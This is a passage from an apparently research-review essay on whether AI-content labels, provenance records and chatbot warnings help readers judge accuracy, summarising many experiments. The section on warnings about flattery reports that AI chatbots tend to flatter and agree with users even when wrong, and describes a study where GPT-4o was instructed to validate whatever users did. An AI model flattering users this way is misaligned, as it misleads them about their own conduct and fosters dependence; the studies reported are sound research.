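People could tell correct posts from false ones reasonably well without the label, but rated them about equally credible with it.

Lin and Zhang attribute the result to readers' associations with machines. They argue that the label makes readers think of machines as objective and unbiased (the machine heuristic), so they examine a factual-sounding rumour less closely. Correct posts, they argue, depend more on explanation, for which readers value human expertise and accountability, so the stereotype of AI as competent but cold counts against these posts. Lin and Zhang add that Chinese audiences tend to be more favourable to AI than Western ones. But they did not measure whether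 participants found the labelled posts more objective or colder, so their account remains a conjecture.

The way they chose the posts suggests a simpler explanation. They first had 50 people rate the credibility of 16 drafts, and kept correct posts only if they scored above 3.5 and false ones only if they scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Every post therefore began as fairly clearly credible or fairly clearly not. If the label just made people less sure of their judgement, they would tend to give ratings nearer the middle, so correct posts would fall and false ones would rise, even if nobody thought AI was objective.

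The simpler explanation accounts for the direction of both changes, but less easily for their sizes. False posts gained more than three times as many points as correct posts lost, whereas both changes would have been 0.42 points if the ratings had met halfway. The explanation still works if readers tend to believe posts they are unsure about, perhaps because they think most popular-science posts are true. Otherwise, the label must also have made people more trusting, as Lin and Zhang suppose.

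Participants' attitudes to AI suggest that beliefs about machines also play some role. For the posts about food, the label raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively few negative attitudes to AI, but by only 0.69 among people with relatively many. It lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.19 points in the first group and 0.44 in the second. The label's effect was therefore less favourable to both kinds of post among people who disliked AI more. Uncertainty alone would not predict this, so both explanations could be partly right.

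An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by including rumours that most people believe and true posts that most people doubt. If the label works by making readers unsure, it should make the believable rumours less credible and the implausible truths more credible. If it makes factual-sounding claims seem objective, the believable rumours should gain even more credibility. Under either explanation, the label made people worse at telling which of the eight posts were true.

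It is much less certain that the label would have the same effect on other posts. Each participant saw only four false posts, and the two about food seem to account for most of the gain. At an average level of negative attitudes, the label raised the credibility of the food posts by 1.05 points, so the overall rise of 0.71 implies a rise of only about 0.37 for the two about disease. Lin and Zhang found no significant sign that differences between individual posts affected the ratings, but they acknowledge that having so few posts made such an effect hard to detect.

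Altay and Gilardi's results also count against treating uncertainty as a general effect of AI labels. In their experiment too, false headlines were rated well below true ones without the label, and the label lowered the false headlines' ratings further. The two experiments differ in the country, the subject, the red warning and the posts, so any of these might explain the different results.

### Labels that readers miss

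In some experiments, the label had no effect. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 people each read one of six short texts about nutrition. Naming AI as the source made no difference to how trustworthy or interesting they found the text, or to whether they intended to act on it or share it. But only 41.5% of the people whose text named AI as the source noticed this.

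The experiment could therefore easily have produced a null result even if the label lowers trust. Suppose the label lowers trust by 0.16 points among people who see it, about as much as in Wang's experiment, and has no effect on people who don't. If 41.5% see it, the average drop is only 0.07 points. With two groups of 387 people, and ratings that typically vary by about a point from person to person, random variation alone would often produce a difference that large.

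Comparing people who noticed the label with those who did not would not show whether it had an effect. König and colleagues found that those who noticed it tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition, and such people may judge a text differently even without a label. They might also need the warning least. The experiment on political messages is a better example of a real null result because most of its participants had noticed the label and believed it.

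People do look at labels in the laboratory. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and brain activity of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-made faces, some labelled with their source. Labelled faces drew more but shorter glances than unlabelled ones, and brain responses differed within a fraction of a second. People looking at a single face in a laboratory pay closer attention than most people give to a line of small print.

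A more prominent label would reach more people, but with most of the effects described above, this would only spread the doubt more widely.

### What happens to unlabelled items

Some AI content goes unlabeled because detection tools miss it and many people don't disclose it. A reader who sees labels on some posts may conclude that the others are human-made or genuine. Researchers studying fact-checks call a similar inference the implied truth effect. When some false stories carry a warning, people believe the unmarked false stories more.

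Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with pictures in April 2025. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six genuine news photographs and six images that AI had made or altered. One altered image falsely showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after a real fight. Participants rated whether the event in each post had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. One group saw no labels. In the other two, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

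Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, and the stronger wording worked no better than the plain one. The bare label worked as its supporters hope in this study because AI involvement in these pictures was good evidence that the scene was not what it seemed, while the photographs showed real events. The same label on an AI-made illustration above an accurate article might mislead readers about the article.

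Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth of the direct effect. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Only the increase for genuine photographs was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two differ. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the overall rise with an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues on fact-checking labels, in which belief in unmarked headlines rose by about a third as much as belief in marked ones fell.

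Some increase in trust in unlabelled images is reasonable. Half of the 12 images were genuine. With labels on three of the fakes, six of the nine remaining images were genuine, so a participant who knew these numbers should have raised her trust in those nine by much more than 0.019. But any such increase also applies to the three unlabelled fakes.

If labels lower belief in labeled fakes by 0.091 and raise belief in unlabeled ones by 0.019, they reduce total belief in fakes only when they cover more than about 17% of them. This assumes that the rise stays the same size however many labels people see, which is doubtful because a platform that labels very few fakes may do little to make people trust unlabeled content.

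Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. In their second experiment, the estimate was a rise of 0.04 on the six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, that interval runs from about −0.008 to 0.022. It includes the increase that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured, so the two findings need not conflict. The effect on unlabelled items is probably small, and may be close to zero for text.

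Mixing can also change how people treat the labelled items. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), people rated how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles, all of which humans had written. In the first experiment, 389 people rated the same ten profiles. Some believed that an AI system had written all ten, and the others believed that the hosts had. The average rating was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups. In two further experiments, participants believed that people had written some of the profiles and AI had written others. They trusted hosts less if the profile had an AI label or if they suspected that AI had written it.

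Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. It suggests that a label can do harm by inviting comparison, and that labelling everything on a site might do less harm than labelling some of it. In Wang's experiment, the label lowered an article's perceived accuracy even though each participant read only one. Readers of what looks like a BBC page probably expect a human author and compare the article with that expectation.

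Unlike Wang's participants, the Airbnb participants had also read a short explanation that hosts entered some information and the system turned it into a profile. They therefore had reason to think that the facts came from a person and only the wording from a machine. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, readers who learned that AI had drafted an article from a journalist's sources did not rate it lower either.

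## Disclosures that say how AI was used and who checked the result

Readers who see only "AI-generated" tend to assume that AI wrote everything, so an obvious fix is to tell them how it was used. A newsroom might explain that AI suggested a structure, a journalist rewrote the draft and an editor checked the facts. These details could prevent an undeserved loss of trust, but they would help readers tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones only if the details differed between the two. A sentence about human review would help in this way if reviewed articles contained fewer errors and newsrooms left the sentence off unreviewed articles.

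### One line or a paragraph

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested three levels of disclosure detail on 40 people from around a research campus. They took six stories from mainstream news outlets, three about politics and three about lifestyle, and had ChatGPT produce two short versions of each. One version stayed close to the original text, and the other was largely ChatGPT's own writing.

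Participants read four articles in each of three sessions. The first session had no disclosures. In the second and third, one group saw a one-line disclosure above each article and the other saw a paragraph. For the largely generated articles, the line was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The paragraph said AI was used for developing the story, writing, and putting the facts together. It also said that human editors had reviewed the final version, mentioned the outlet's principles, and gave an address for reporting errors.

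After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, giving a total score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see the headline and publisher of the original story. After each session, they rated the fictional outlet in the same way and decided whether they would subscribe to it. Six people said they had missed or not read a disclosure, so Prajod and colleagues analysed the other 34. Judging by the subscription figures, 16 of them saw the line and 18 saw the paragraph.

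| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure did not visibly lower trust. The paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.94 to 9.18, but not in political ones (10.57 and 10.69), and trust in the outlet hardly changed. Subscriptions fell much further, to 28%, but that is only 10 of 36 decisions, and the difference from no disclosure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). The difference was significant only for sessions with largely AI-generated articles, after which 4 of the 18 people would have subscribed.

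The rise in source-checking is harder to interpret. All participants read the undisclosed articles first and believed that tokens were limited, so some may have saved theirs for later sessions. Eight said they had used a token because they had reached the last article. More participants cited interest or curiosity (22) than trust (19) as a reason for checking.

Prompting readers to check the source could still be the most useful effect of a disclosure, because they may find mistakes. But this improves their judgement only if they check more often where mistakes are more likely. Prajod and colleagues did not vary the articles' accuracy, so their results cannot show whether people checked the articles that were more likely to contain mistakes or withdrew trust from accurate ones.

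Prajod and colleagues suggest that the paragraph-long disclosure may have overloaded readers with information. It also revealed more use of AI. For the lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned only an extra layer in the editing process, while the longer one listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have objected to these additional uses of AI rather than to the length of the text.

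Trusting News, an organisation that advises newsrooms, ran a much larger experiment with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 3,995 Americans read a story with no label, a label stating that no AI was used, or one of four AI labels. The shortest AI label stated only that AI was used. The second added how it was used, the third added the human review, and the fourth added the reason for using AI.

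Confidence in the news organisation rose as the AI labels became more informative, but it stayed below the level seen with no label or with the "no AI" label. Readers were more likely to notice the longer labels, so the higher confidence did not come from people overlooking them.

The two experiments had opposite results, but their shortest labels also differed. Prajod's single line already described roughly what AI had done, whereas the shortest label in the Trusting News experiment did not. Perhaps a few words about AI's role restore most of the lost trust, and further detail adds little or reminds readers of more things to worry about. The difference could also be due to chance, since the smaller experiment had only 34 people. The larger one is better evidence of whether detail improves on a bare label.

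The improvement was mostly among people who already trusted the news. Those who distrusted it had little confidence in the organisation whichever label they saw. The bare label lowered trust the most among people who knew a lot about how journalists work, and the added detail reduced that loss.

Some longer AI disclosures add details unrelated to human involvement. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, replies from social media bots and news posts with AI-made images. Some students saw simple AI labels. Others could also read that a large language model powered the bot, and saw a longer image label that said the AI had learned from many images and advised them to "carefully discern".

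The simple label raised trust in the bots but lowered trust in the news posts. The detailed version had no significant effect on trust in the bots, and it made students less willing to share the news. The longer image label combined a technical fact with a warning, so either could explain the result. Half of the news texts were fake, but the estimates combine real and fake texts, so they do not show whether students became more cautious about the fake ones in particular.

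### What readers ask for

If newsrooms asked readers which disclosure to use, most would choose the long one. Of Prajod's 34 participants, 22 preferred the paragraph-long disclosure, even though it had the worst scores for trust and subscriptions. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% of people wanted journalists to be open about their use of AI.

Trusting News also worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, which put disclosures on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. After seeing the disclosure, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. Yet 47% felt positive about the information in the disclosure, and 32% felt negative. Some people evidently welcomed the disclosure but trusted the story less because of it. Many wanted to know more about how and why the newsroom had used AI and how people had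 overseen it.

The survey had no comparison group. Its respondents had chosen to take part, so it probably attracted people with strong feelings about AI. Respondents also had to judge how a label had changed their own trust. Even a perfect survey of preferences would not show which disclosure calibrates trust. Readers may want to know that an editor checked an article, and have a right to know it, but knowing this may not help them spot an article in which the editor missed a wrong figure. Journalists had reviewed the AI-assisted content in all of these stories. If they did so competently, much of the loss of trust was probably unwarranted.

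Fifteen of Prajod's participants suggested some form of compromise in which a short label opens into a longer explanation. In a second Trusting News experiment, with 2,008 people, only 44% noticed labels that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, while more than 80% noticed labels at the side or foot of the article. If the whole disclosure were hidden behind an icon, many readers would therefore miss it.

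### The penalty for the person who discloses

Better wording may not help if readers object to a person using AI in the first place. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the number of participants at more than 5,000. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers disclosed it.

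Schilke and Reimann explain the trust penalty in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. People expect human effort in grading, writing and design, and using AI departs from that expectation. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust through three judgements. A manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates first seems to be working in an unusual way, then seems less committed to her job, and then less authentic, because the decisions may not be her own. A second experiment found the same result.

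Trust still fell when people disclosed that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Similarly, in the Trusting News experiment, a label that mentioned human review lowered confidence less than a label without that detail, but people were still less confident than when there was no label.

The trust penalty for disclosing AI use was smaller among people who thought AI was accurate, so doubts about the quality of the work probably explain some of it. But even these people trusted the discloser less, so such doubts cannot explain all of it. Schilke and Reimann, quoted in Glessmer (2025), also write that people trust the human discloser even less than an AI agent doing the same task alone, which doubts about AI would not explain.

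These experiments therefore measure trust in a person or a firm, which is different from belief in a text. A student may think that a professor who grades with AI is lazy and still accept that 64% is the right mark, so a 16% fall in trust in the professor does not mean that students would reject 16% more of the correct marks. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change how much people trusted the quality of the writing, but made the writer seem less qualified and less hard-working.

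When readers cannot check a text, their trust in its author can still affect how much they believe it, because they use the author's diligence as a clue. This would improve their judgement if people who use AI check their work less carefully. The experiments compared reactions to disclosure and were not designed to test whether they do.

Trust fell more when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person disclosed it. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article by the two researchers, concludes that being upfront may be the better policy. That depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Hiding AI use then lowers trust less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. If careful people disclose anyway and careless people don't,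 readers who distrust disclosed work will trust the more reliable authors least.

### When the stated source is wrong

A statement that a human reviewed AI output is easy to write but hard for readers to verify. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* offers newsrooms a fill-in template with separate spaces for the fact-checking and the human check. An editor could complete it truthfully after spending an hour with the sources or a minute skimming the draft. Suppose one AI draft in ten contains a serious error, and careful review cuts this to one in fifty while a skim catches almost nothing. The same disclosure could then appear on articles with very different error rates, and readers couldn't tell them apart.

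In Prajod's experiment, the researchers used the largely generated articles as ChatGPT wrote them, except that they deleted a paragraph when an article was too long. They told readers that humans had reviewed the final version, which was accurate enough, but many readers would probably imagine a more thorough review.

False information about a source can also change how people judge the content. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 American adults rate personal finance advice. They wrote each piece in the style of an AI assistant (neutral and analytical), a professional planner (structured) and an online forum (informal), keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some participants saw the correct source, some a wrong one and some none.

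Without labels, people already rated the expert style above the AI style on 8 of 10 measures. Correct labels had only one significant effect, apparently on the AI-style advice, which people rated as fitting the person's situation better (d = 0.40). When a false label credited AI-style advice to an expert or a forum, its ratings for fit and overall quality both rose by 0.42, and the expert style's lead on fit shrank by 0.36. False labels thus made the styles harder to tell apart on fit, but correct labels raised fit ratings by nearly the same amount, which suggests that having any label may have contributed.

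Kapadia and colleagues take this as a sign that inaccurate disclosure undermines calibration, but the evidence is more limited. Every style carried the same recommendation, so participants had no better advice to find. Someone who can tell a planner's prose from a chatbot's may still fail to notice that both recommend a bad loan. The experiment does show that the same AI-style advice can seem better when people think it came from somewhere else.

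### Records of origin and edits

Engineers have tried to make provenance harder to fake with content credentials, which are signed records attached to files such as photographs and videos. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as a set of statements about where a file came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. A cryptographic signature binds the statements to the file, so software can detect later tampering.

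Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran an early test, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed. Five posts were honest. Of the four misleading ones, two combined separate pictures and two used unaltered material to support a false claim. Participants rated their agreement with each post's claim from 1 to 5. They then rated the same posts again, this time showing an icon that opened the file's history.

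About half of the participants saw only intact records, and the rest saw a mix of intact, incomplete and invalid ones. A record becomes incomplete when someone edits the file with software that does not support the standard, and invalid when someone tampers with it. The table shows how agreement changed after participants saw the records.

| Record | Honest posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
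| Intact, all records in the feed intact | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Intact, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The first row shows the effect a calibrating disclosure should have. People believed the misleading posts less, without believing the honest ones less. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because participants rated everything twice and knew that the records were the new element. But it makes sense, because the record of a combined picture displayed the original pictures. Anyone who opened it could see how the fake was made, which a statement like "AI helped with the editing" would not show. Agreement with the claims about the two combined pictures fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points.

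The results were different for unaltered pictures. One misleading post used a genuine photograph of a meteor, taken from an angle that made it look as if it was falling into a volcano. Agreement rose by an average of 0.21 for the two unedited lifestyle posts, one honest and one misleading, but the average movement towards the truth was zero. The misleading post must therefore have gained about as much agreement as the honest one. The provenance record was correct, yet it apparently made a false claim more believable. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes the general point that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but do not verify that the event happened.

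Broken records did more harm, and in two comparisons they hurt an honest post more than a misleading one. The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because different posts had different kinds of record, but Feng and colleagues also compared the same post across feeds. Marking an honest news article's record as incomplete lowered agreement by 0.43 points relative to an intact record, but the same mark had no detectable effect on a misleading image. An invalid record lowered agreement by 1.16 points for another honest article and by only 0.54 for a misleading video.

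Feng and colleagues think that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Several described the coloured warning icon as a sign that something was wrong with the image. The researchers deliberately left the terms unexplained to imitate a first encounter on a real platform, so explaining them might reduce the confusion. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a study of 15 viewers, found that people who thought well of a creator's account of the AI editing did not consistently trust what the picture showed, so at least these viewers often judged the two separately.

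Intact provenance records can also raise trust. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports that, in an experiment with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway, the labels made news images seem more credible and increased trust in the source. This is useful if labelled images deserve more trust than unlabelled ones, but it would be a problem if people extended that trust to genuine pictures with false captions.

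Many honest pictures on real platforms have no record, because credentials are optional and screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a picture's origin, but viewers may not treat it that way, since they are already suspicious of genuine photographs. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,870 British adults, found that many participants believed a real news-agency photograph was synthetic. This belief reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points.

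Provenance records may also be wrong. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the C2PA specifications do not meet their stated security goals. They advise against relying on the specifications yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, where a forged record that looks intact could do the most damage.

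## General warnings that a chatbot may be wrong

Most chatbots carry a standing notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can help people tell the two apart only through what they do after reading it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false answers from AI. It separates scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A user can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism, so researchers have mostly had to guess from people's decisions whether they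 doubted or checked the answer.

Suppose a travel chatbot gives someone 20 answers, two of them wrong, and she has time to check five. If a warning persuades her to check but she picks the five at random, she will catch a quarter of the errors on average. To do better, she needs some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong, either from her own knowledge or from a notice about where the system tends to fail.

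### Warnings about flattery

Some warnings concern a chatbot's manner more than its facts. AI systems tend to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after a sycophantic chatbot advised them on it. They also trusted that chatbot more than one that did not flatter them.

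Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning, which some lawmakers have proposed as a remedy, could undo this. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

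One group saw no banner above the chat. A second group saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table shows the change in the average response, in standard deviations, for each banner compared with no banner.

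| | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | within 0.08 of zero | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | within 0.08 of zero | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | within 0.08 of zero | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | within 0.08 of zero | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
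| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measure. Both flattery warnings slightly but significantly lowered all four opinions of the chatbot in the table. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence. The gap is clearest for the longest warning, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 and left willingness to repair almost unchanged. It is much less clear for people's belief that they were in the right. That belief fell by 0.09, which does not count as a reliable change, while trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11, which does. Because these drops are so similar, they are weak evidence that the warning affected trust in performance but not people's belief that they were right.

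Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. They planned to conclude that a warning did no meaningful good only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. Of the four results for the two flattery warnings on rightness and repair, only the longest warning's effect on repair meets this standard. The other three don't rule out a modest benefit.

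There are good reasons why a warning might change people's opinions of a flattering chatbot more than it weakens the flattery's effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings, and the warnings they tested did not make people feel less understood or cared for. People may also believe that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they are being flattered themselves. Finally, a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

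Cheng's experiment suggests another reason. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely than the non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's perspective. A user who takes the banner seriously can discount the chatbot's praise, but the banner does not give her the other side of the story. Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the chatbot itself, for example by having it offer several perspectives or ask questions before it takes the user's side.

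Their experiment also doesn't show whether the banner calibrates trust, because everyone talked to a flattering chatbot. The same banner might have lowered trust in a candid chatbot just as much. Some participants were presumably in the right, so the chatbot's verdict on them was correct, however it was reached. A good warning would make people who had behaved badly less sure of themselves without making the others doubt themselves, and an average over both groups cannot show whether that happened.

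### When researchers measure only opinions or intentions

The flattery warnings would have seemed successful if researchers had used only the trust questionnaire. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from Spearing and colleagues, who warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims written by AI.

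Asking people what they intend to do only partly solves the problem. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and sleep. Half of them also saw a short panel beneath each answer, with a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and a recommendation to check authoritative sources and consult professionals. The panel also included labels such as "authoritative source A", which did not refer to real sources.

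People who saw these additions intended more strongly to check the answer (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale) and found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy (5.20 against 5.39). They intended to rely on it about as much as the others did (4.97 against 5.03). The questions about checking asked whether people would compare other channels, prefer authoritative sources and consult professionals or experienced people. The panel had just given nearly the same advice, so some of the increase may be people repeating it. When given the chance to open a panel of source information, 42% of those who saw the additions did so, compared with 27% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

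Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in a "trust calibration index", which is the intention to rely minus the intention to check, with both put on a common scale. A lower score counts as better, so someone who planned to check every answer and follow none would score extremely well. The index does not depend on whether the answers were right, and every participant saw the same two cautiously written answers. It therefore measures caution and cannot show calibration, though caution may well be useful for older users who trust chatbots too much.

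*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a smaller study, claims the opposite, that disclaimers can make people trust AI too much. Its 52 participants, most of them highly educated, rated short paragraphs of general advice on finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or at the top. The disclaimer for the AI advice said that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across all the paragraphs.

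The study included paragraphs without disclaimers, but Todkar doesn't report whether people trusted them more or less. He compares trust between subjects, and between paragraphs with and without persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". For the disclaimers, he reports how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was between 3.23 and 3.40 out of 5 for the three kinds of disclaimer, and placement had no significant effect. For paragraphs with no disclaimer, the average was 3.12. Since people reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, these ratings are a poor guide to how much the actual disclaimers influenced them.

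The claim about overconfidence is based on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Some people probably take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. But Todkar did not compare participants' confidence with the accuracy of what they read, and in Ibrahim's far larger experiment, explicit warnings lowered trust on average.

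### Warnings about factual errors

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. A message attributed to ChatGPT, shown with or without the warning, then argued for the diagnosis the student had rejected, and the student could change the answer. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

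The title slightly overstates the warning's failure, because there was little over-reliance to reduce. The students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of only 0.15, about half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that further caution made little difference. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds of changing a diagnosis. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the students also had no wrong advice to resist.

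Two experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task with clear right answers. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. Before starting, some read a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all of which had 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. Participants then classified 25 more samples without help. The second of these experiments added a group who never had the AI's help.

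The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was wrong.

| | No warning | Warning | Never had AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (198 people), with AI | 30% | 17% | |
| First experiment, after the AI was off | 28% | 14% | |
| Second experiment (243 people), with AI | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| Second experiment, after the AI was off | 24% | 15% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the warning did what a calibrating disclosure should. It cut errors by almost half where the AI was wrong, and apparently didn't make people reject good advice more often. On equally close samples with 40% dark cells, where the AI was right, people made errors about 6% of the time with or without the warning.

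The second experiment used the same task and warning, but the benefit while the AI was on shrank to three points, which was not statistically significant. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI made about 3.8 errors each if they had read the warning and 3.9 if they had not, while people working alone made about 1.9. The AI helped a little on the samples with 40% dark cells, which people working alone found harder, but it did far more harm on the samples it got wrong.

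After the AI was turned off, people who had read the warning no longer did significantly worse than those who had always worked alone, while people who had not read it still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's bias. But in this experiment, unlike the first, the difference between people who had and had not read the warning was not significant. The nine-point gap was in the same direction as in the first experiment, so the warning probably gave some protection, but how much is unknown.

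People kept following the AI even though most knew it could be wrong. In the second experiment, more than 80% of those who had its help noticed that it made mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They could have checked each recommendation by looking at the picture in front of them, but they still gave the AI's answer in about a third of the cases where it was wrong.

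### A disclaimer that improved discrimination

The most encouraging result comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

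One group saw the plain advice. For a second group, every piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw coloured highlights on the words the model was least certain about. A fourth received an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers the logic questions on which the person and the advice initially disagreed, and adds d′, calculated from the two rates.

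| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer made people follow wrong advice less often, but seem to have had the same effect on right advice. With the disclaimer, people followed wrong advice less often and right advice, if anything, slightly more often. Bo and colleagues judged each format by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04). Being warier of all advice can also raise the ratio without making people better at telling right from wrong, but it would have made them follow right advice less often, which did not happen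 with the disclaimer.

In the jar task, the same disclaimer seems only to have made people more cautious. People followed helpful advice, meaning they moved more than halfway towards it, 74% of the time with the disclaimer and 80% without it. For unhelpful advice, the figures were 53% and 61%. None of these differences was significant, and people's ability to tell helpful from unhelpful advice (d′) stayed at about 0.57.

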